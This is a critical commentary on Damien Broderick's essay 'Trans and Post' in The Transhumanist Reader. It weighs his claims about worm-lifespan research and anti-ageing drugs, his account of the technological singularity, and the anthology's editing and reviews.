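Broderick's evidence that any of this is possible comes from nematode worms. He says geneticists have made them live "as much as seven times longer" than normal, and credits the discoveries to Kenyon. *A C. elegans mutant that lives twice as long as wild type* (1993), from her laboratory, showed that mutations in a single gene, daf-2, could more than double the lifespan of the nematode *C. elegans*. The gene codes for a receptor that responds to insulin-like hormones, and helps control whether a crowded or starving larva enters a dormant, very long-lived state. The mutations may switch on part of the same survival programme in adults.

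The larger figure comes from Arantes-Oliveira, Berman and Kenyon (2003), in *Healthy Animals with Extreme Longevity*. They removed the reproductive system from daf-2 mutants, which then lived up to four times as long as normal worms. Fagan (2003) explains in *Pushing Longevity to the Max* that they also used RNA interference, which silences genes, to weaken the hormone signal further. The treated worms lived 124 days on average, compared with 20 for normal worms. They were as active as normal worms, and only about 15 percent died in the first 90 days.

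That is a sixfold increase, so Broderick's figure is a little high for this experiment. He may have rounded up, or had another laboratory in mind. *Extending Life-Span in C. elegans* (Houthoofd, Braeckman and colleagues, 2004) reports that daf-2 mutants grown in a sterile liquid lived 6.3 times the normal lifespan, or 7.5 times if only adult life is counted. The difference hardly matters. Broderick's omission of the surgery, which made Kenyon's longest-lived worms sterile, matters more. Those worms also eventually died. The experiment is evidence for longer healthy life, and Broderick goes well beyond that evidence when he says it "looks very much like the first step" towards abolishing death.

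He then quotes Kenyon's argument that the same system controls lifespan in flies and mice, and so very probably in humans. But a shared system can have effects of very different sizes. Kern, Srivastava and colleagues (2023), in *C. elegans ageing is accelerated by a self-destructive reproductive programme*, compare mutations in one gene of this pathway. They multiply median lifespan by up to about 10 in the worm, about 1.07 in the fruit fly and about 1.02 in the mouse. For a person who would otherwise live to 80, the mouse figure would mean less than two extra years. (Other interventions have done better in mice, though none comes near sixfold.)

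Kern and colleagues think worms are unusual because they wear themselves out by reproducing, as Pacific salmon do. A *C. elegans* hermaphrodite, which fertilises its own eggs, breaks down its intestine to make yolk that can feed its young. When the researchers used a laser to remove the cells that give rise to eggs and sperm, hermaphrodites lived much longer, but females from closely related species gained very little. If this explanation is right, much of the gain in worms' lifespan came from blocking a self-destructive process that humans don't have. Kern and colleagues still consider the worm a good model for some mechanisms of ageing, but they suggest that animals which breed repeatedly may have no single mechanism that could slow ageing so much.

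Pinnelli and colleagues searched the literature up to August 2026 and found no drug with definitive evidence of extending life in healthy humans. Small trials of senolytics, drugs that kill worn-out cells that no longer divide, have shown that the drugs can reach their targets in patients with particular diseases, but not that they slow ageing generally. Lamming (2026), in *Bench to bedside*, calls rapamycin, originally a drug for suppressing the immune system, the most reproducible anti-ageing drug. The number of rapamycin trials is growing, and more people are taking the drug without waiting for the results.

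Metformin, a common diabetes drug, shows how slowly evidence accumulates. Patients who start taking it have lower death rates in some observational studies, but they may differ from other people in ways that explain the result. The TAME trial would follow more than 3,000 people without diabetes, aged 65 to 80, for six years to see whether the drug delays several diseases of old age. The review *Geroprotective Effects of Drugs Modulating Metabolic Pathways* describes the trial as planned and reports no results. A trial that measured lifespan itself could take decades.

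Pinnelli and colleagues found much stronger evidence for fitness, a good diet, regular sleep, social contact and not smoking. This supports Broderick's advice to adopt healthy habits during "the next decade or three", but not his hope that a cure for ageing will follow. The anthology was published in 2013, so the first decade ended without a proven treatment and the third ends in 2043.

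## The singularity and the essay's place in the anthology

Broderick's advice to stay alive until treatments arrive makes sense only if technology is advancing fast. Some transhumanists expect progress to accelerate until it brings about a technological singularity, the subject of Broderick's earlier book *The Spike*. However, "Trans and Post" never uses the word "singularity".

### What stands in for the word

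Broderick writes that the technologies now converging will probably form "an ever-steepening escalator of radical change". At the top he imagines enhanced people who meet AI minds or merge with them. Citing *The Spike* on the future of work, he says that by 2050 "very few jobs will remain unchanged", and most of today's work will be gone or nearly gone because smart machines will do it by molecular manufacturing. He expects that societies will have to rebuild their economies and that building utopia will occupy ageless people in their free time.

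In his 1993 essay on the singularity, reprinted as chapter 35 of The Transhumanist Reader, Vernor Vinge lists the automation of increasingly skilled jobs among the signs that a singularity is near. Readers of that chapter would recognise that Broderick is describing the singularity, but others would probably take the passage for an ordinary, if bold, forecast about employment.

The escalator passage began as a summary of Broderick's own book, *The Spike*. In his 2002 newspaper review, he wrote "I have an interest to declare here", called the book one of the first studies of these technologies, and described it as showing that they would form the escalator. By 2013 he had removed the declaration and the title from this passage and replaced "showing" with "probably". He cites the book later in the essay, so he was hardly hiding it. He may have felt that an essayist, unlike a newspaper reviewer,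 doesn't have to declare an interest.

The cut makes the next lines harder to follow. Broderick finds it remarkable that a conservative like Fukuyama should adopt "just this view". In 2002 readers knew the view was Broderick's and could see that he was claiming Fukuyama as a convert. The claim was doubtful even then, because Fukuyama was writing about biotechnology, and Broderick complains on the following page that Fukuyama ignores or dismisses AI and nanotechnology.

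Broderick predicts that few jobs will stay as they are and that most present work will disappear. The first prediction is much more likely to come true, since a job can change a great deal and still exist. The second requires machines that can do most of what people are now paid for, and Broderick expects these to use molecular manufacturing. But software that replaced office workers would partly fulfil the second prediction without molecular manufacturing.

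Broderick also suggests that the Great Recession was "to some extent" an early effect of accelerating technology. He offers no evidence for this, and the usual explanation, the collapse of the American housing market and the banks that had lent against it, accounts for the recession without accelerating technology.

### Broderick on the singularity in chapter 37

Broderick discusses the singularity openly in his part of chapter 37, an exchange among eight writers that dates from 1998 and first appeared in Extropy Online in 2000. A note still describes *The Last Mortal Generation*, which came out in 1999, as "forthcoming".

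Broderick reports that a number of scientists expect the singularity "around 2050, or maybe as early as 2020". He calls it the Spike because a graph of accelerating progress over time eventually rises almost vertically. He wrote this in 1998 and kept the 2020 date in the 2013 anthology, although he moved nearly all the dates in "Trans and Post".

Broderick defines Vinge's singularity as "just a barrier to confident anticipation of future technologies", which is only part of what Vinge means. In chapter 35, Vinge calls superhuman intelligence the essence of the singularity and says that without it we would merely get a glut of technical riches. He wrote in 1993 that he would be surprised if it arrived before 2005 or after 2030, and he stood by those dates in 2003.

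Broderick then sets out three versions of the idea, taken from the Swedish researcher Anders Sandberg. In the Transcension, people become something more than human and unknowable, perhaps by uploading their minds to computers. The Inflexion Point is the moment when steeply rising progress begins to slow, as in the upper half of an S-shaped curve. The Prediction Horizon, or Wall, is the date beyond which we can no longer foresee or understand much of what happens. It resembles the Transcension only because of our ignorance, since things could become too strange for us to predict without anyone becoming godlike.

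Sandberg thought the Transcension the most dangerous of these ideas because it overwhelms people and makes them feel helpless. They say that nobody can know anything about the world after the singularity and stop thinking, much as a believer might appeal to the will of God. Broderick shares this worry. He calls the whole idea "a profoundly suspect suggestion", compares it with prophecies of the Rapture, and regrets that its predicted dates fall so close to those given by the superstitious. He wants "not reverence but hard thinking and public dialogue", and warns that if people put off the discussion because the subject seems frightening or silly, they will lose their chance to influence what happens.

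Broderick himself doesn't entirely heed Sandberg's warning. A few lines later, he writes that science promises to deliver what religions have only preached as a distant reward. Max More is less enthusiastic in his own comment. He attributes the singularity's appeal partly to the "essence of Christian apocalyptic and millenarian hopes", and he expects even a superintelligent machine to need money, allies and time before it could change much.

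It is also hard to reconcile a barrier to prediction with a call to steer. Nick Bostrom points out in the same chapter that if we could know nothing about the world after the singularity, we would have no reason to try to make it go well, because we couldn't tell what our actions would lead to. Broderick needs a weaker barrier that hides the details but leaves some connection between what people decide beforehand and what they get. He probably meant something like this, since he asks for analysis of "the path to the Spike" and not of life beyond it.

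Alexander Chislenko, an AI theorist, raises a more basic doubt about the curve. He recalls working out with his son how soon the boy would be as tall as a giraffe if his height kept doubling every five years. He says people had drawn similar curves for population and then for energy use, and each time growth slowed and they turned to something else. This doesn't show that computing or AI must slow down too. But the shape of a curve alone doesn't establish that it will continue, and Broderick offers little more than that shape in "Trans and Post" when he says that accelerating change "will ensure" the transformation of work by 2050.

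### Transhumanism without a singularity

In their introduction to Part VIII, the editors complain that observers too often assume all transhumanists expect a singularity. They describe three models of it:

- **Event Horizon**, which they associate with Vinge: superhuman intelligence arrives, and we cannot predict what follows.
- **Accelerating Change**, which they associate with the inventor Ray Kurzweil: technology feeds on itself and grows exponentially, along curves smooth enough to allow accurate forecasts of some new technologies.
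- **Intelligence Explosion**: minds that can improve themselves do so again and again, very fast, until they reach limits set by physics or computation.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI, had used the same three names in a 2007 essay that Sandberg cites in chapter 36. The editors add that the models contradict one another when stated precisely, above all about whether the future is predictable. (Their sentence on this point accidentally credits the Event Horizon with "inherent predictability", when they must mean the reverse.)

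Broderick uses different models of the singularity in his two chapters. His comment in chapter 37 describes an Event Horizon. The escalator and the forecast about jobs in "Trans and Post" fit Accelerating Change, since nobody could predict what work will be like in 2050 if an impenetrable barrier came first. Placing the barrier after 2050 would reconcile the chapters, but in chapter 37 he gives 2050 as the later of his two dates.

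The editors argue that a person can be a transhumanist or believe in a singularity without doing both. Someone might expect machines to far surpass humanity without wanting to improve human beings. The editors say that the roboticist Hans Moravec sometimes seems to expect this and not to mind. Someone else might want people to become posthuman but expect technology to bring this about unevenly, with no singular event. More's doubts in chapter 37 make him a plausible example.

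This distinction matters for "Trans and Post" because some of Broderick's arguments depend on rapid acceleration and others don't. If living for centuries is good, it is good whether the treatments arrive in 2040 or 2400. His claim that altered people would still be human doesn't depend on the speed of progress either. But his hope that some people now alive will escape ageing does, and so does part of his answer to Fukuyama on inequality, where he appeals to the abundance that AI and molecular manufacturing might bring. A transhumanist who expected slow progress could accept most of Broderick's ethics but would need another answer to the problem of a long-lived elite.

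### Building a canon

More gives a history of transhumanism in the anthology's opening chapter. He starts with precursors such as the Renaissance philosopher Pico della Mirandola, who in 1486 imagined God telling Adam to choose his own form, and the Marquis de Condorcet, who suggested in 1795 that human lifespan might come to have no assignable limit. More then traces the idea of a singularity from a conversation between the mathematicians Stanislaw Ulam and John von Neumann, through I. J. Good's "intelligence explosion" of 1965, to later writers who developed it, including Broderick, Bostrom, Kurzweil, Moravec and Vinge.

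More cites a 2001 work by Broderick, which must be the American edition of *The Spike*. The citation places Broderick in the official lineage as a writer on the singularity, although his one full chapter in the anthology is about something else. More also credits modern science fiction, the field in which Broderick had worked longest, with helping to expand our sense of the possible, but says its role is too large a subject to discuss there.

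"Trans and Post" belongs to Part IX, "The World's Most Dangerous Idea", a title the editors took from Fukuyama's 2004 article on transhumanism in Foreign Policy. They write in their introduction that he then "expanded on this claim" in *Our Posthuman Future*, but the book came first, and Broderick had reviewed it in June 2002. His essay responds to the book, which is about regulating biotechnology, and never mentions the article, in which Fukuyama attacked transhumanists by name. Readers who rely on the introduction could easily think that Broderick ignored Fukuyama's best-known charge, when he had written most of his reply two years before Fukuyama made it.

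In Part IX, the editors present Broderick's essay as a response to Fukuyama. They discuss it first, although Russell Blackford's essay comes before it in the book, and borrow Broderick's question whether a victory over decay would be "wicked (as many people assume) or a boon". They don't mention McKibben, whom Broderick discusses in much of the essay's second half.

In the other chapters, Blackford replies to the philosophers Martha Nussbaum and Don Ihde and the theologian Ted Peters. In "A Letter to Mother Nature", from 1999, More thanks her for her work and proposes amendments to the human constitution. The artist Roy Ascott argues that advanced technology may bring people closer to nature. Kurzweil, in a statement from 2004, answers those who want to give up dangerous technologies altogether, and says that society should keep its defences a step ahead of misuse.

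Blackford's chapter is the most useful comparison. He quotes Nussbaum's distinction between struggling against our limits from within human life, which she admires, and trying to leave human life altogether. He grants for the sake of argument that a vastly enhanced life would not suit us as we are. But he replies that an adult's life would not suit a four-year-old either, and the child still grows into it by stages, each of which makes sense at the time. This is a more developed defence of becoming posthuman than anything in "Trans and Post". Blackford also concedes that predictions about future technology are unreliable, and warns transhumanists against turning History into their God.

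None of the critics whom Blackford and Broderick answer has a chapter in the anthology. The editors had an alternative model, since More refers to *H±: Transhumanism and Its Critics* (2011), a collection in which Ihde presents his own views. Leaving the critics out is defensible in a book meant to present one philosophy, but it means that readers of "Trans and Post" cannot use the anthology to check Broderick's descriptions of Fukuyama and McKibben, which are not always fair.

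### Reviews and citations

Early reviews were favorable. Skeptic Ink's *Steven Paul Leiva reviews The Transhumanist Reader* (2013) quotes Leiva as saying that the science fiction writers in the book offer "not just fanciful musings on wild concepts", because they have doctorates and work in universities. He gives Brin, Vinge and Blackford as examples. Leiva does not name Broderick, who also had a doctorate and a university post and had published far more science fiction than Blackford. The publisher's page for More and Vita-More's anthology quotes LIS Trends praising it as a guide to current knowledge, though publishers choose such quotes to sell books.

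PGR's much more hostile review, *Bigger, better, faster, (Max) More! (a.k.a. Reading up on transhumanism)* (2014), called the anthology "the surest sign of transhumanism's philosophical arrival" and treated it as an attempt to establish a canon. PGR was struck by how old much of the material was for a movement devoted to new science, how much came from the Extropians' lists and journal, and how often More held the copyright. "Trans and Post" (chapter 37) fits all of this, since it comes from Extropy Online and More holds the copyright. It supports the complaint about age more than PGR could easily have known, because much of it is older than the note on its first page suggests.

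PGR also found little substantive criticism inside the book. This is true of criticism from outsiders, but in chapter 37 insiders disagree seriously, and several reject the strongest claims for the singularity. PGR's main objection was that the anthology leaves out society and is concerned only with what individuals may do to themselves. The review ends with a reminder that we already have life-extending technologies, such as clean water, sanitation and free access to healthcare. Broderick says much the same on the last page of his argument, where he puts basic public health ahead of anything more exotic. His proposals are thin, but they are an exception to PGR's objection that the anthology leaves out society.

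In Poland, Szymański (2015), in *„Kwintesencja” transhumanizmu*, recommended the anthology as an introduction and summarised the texts he thought most important. His canon was six texts: More's opening chapter, Bostrom's essay on becoming posthuman, the Transhumanist Declaration, Ralph Merkle on uploading, Vinge on the singularity and More's letter to Mother Nature. He added Blackford's chapter as a seventh because he found it critical. He listed "Trans and Post" in the contents but did not include it among the seven.

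The anthology has no critics of transhumanism in it, and Szymański, looking for one in Part IX, mistakes Blackford for an opponent. He attributes to Blackford the objections that transhumanists contradict Darwin and are naive about technology. Blackford describes objections of this kind in order to reject them, and ends by welcoming transhumanism.

Scholars seem to have made little use of Broderick's essay. In early 2025 the record for *Trans and Post* in PhilArchive, an online archive of philosophy papers, listed no citations. This is weak evidence by itself, since the record also lists no references in the essay, which has six. But it is consistent with Szymański's omission. By contrast, the transhumanist organisation Humanity+ has put More's opening chapter on its website, with a note directing readers to the anthology.

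The essay is neglected because scholars can cite other sources on its subjects. They can take a definition of "posthuman" from More or Bostrom, as others do, and the case for choosing children's genes from Stock, who also has a chapter in the anthology. On the singularity, they can cite Vinge or Broderick's book *The Spike*.
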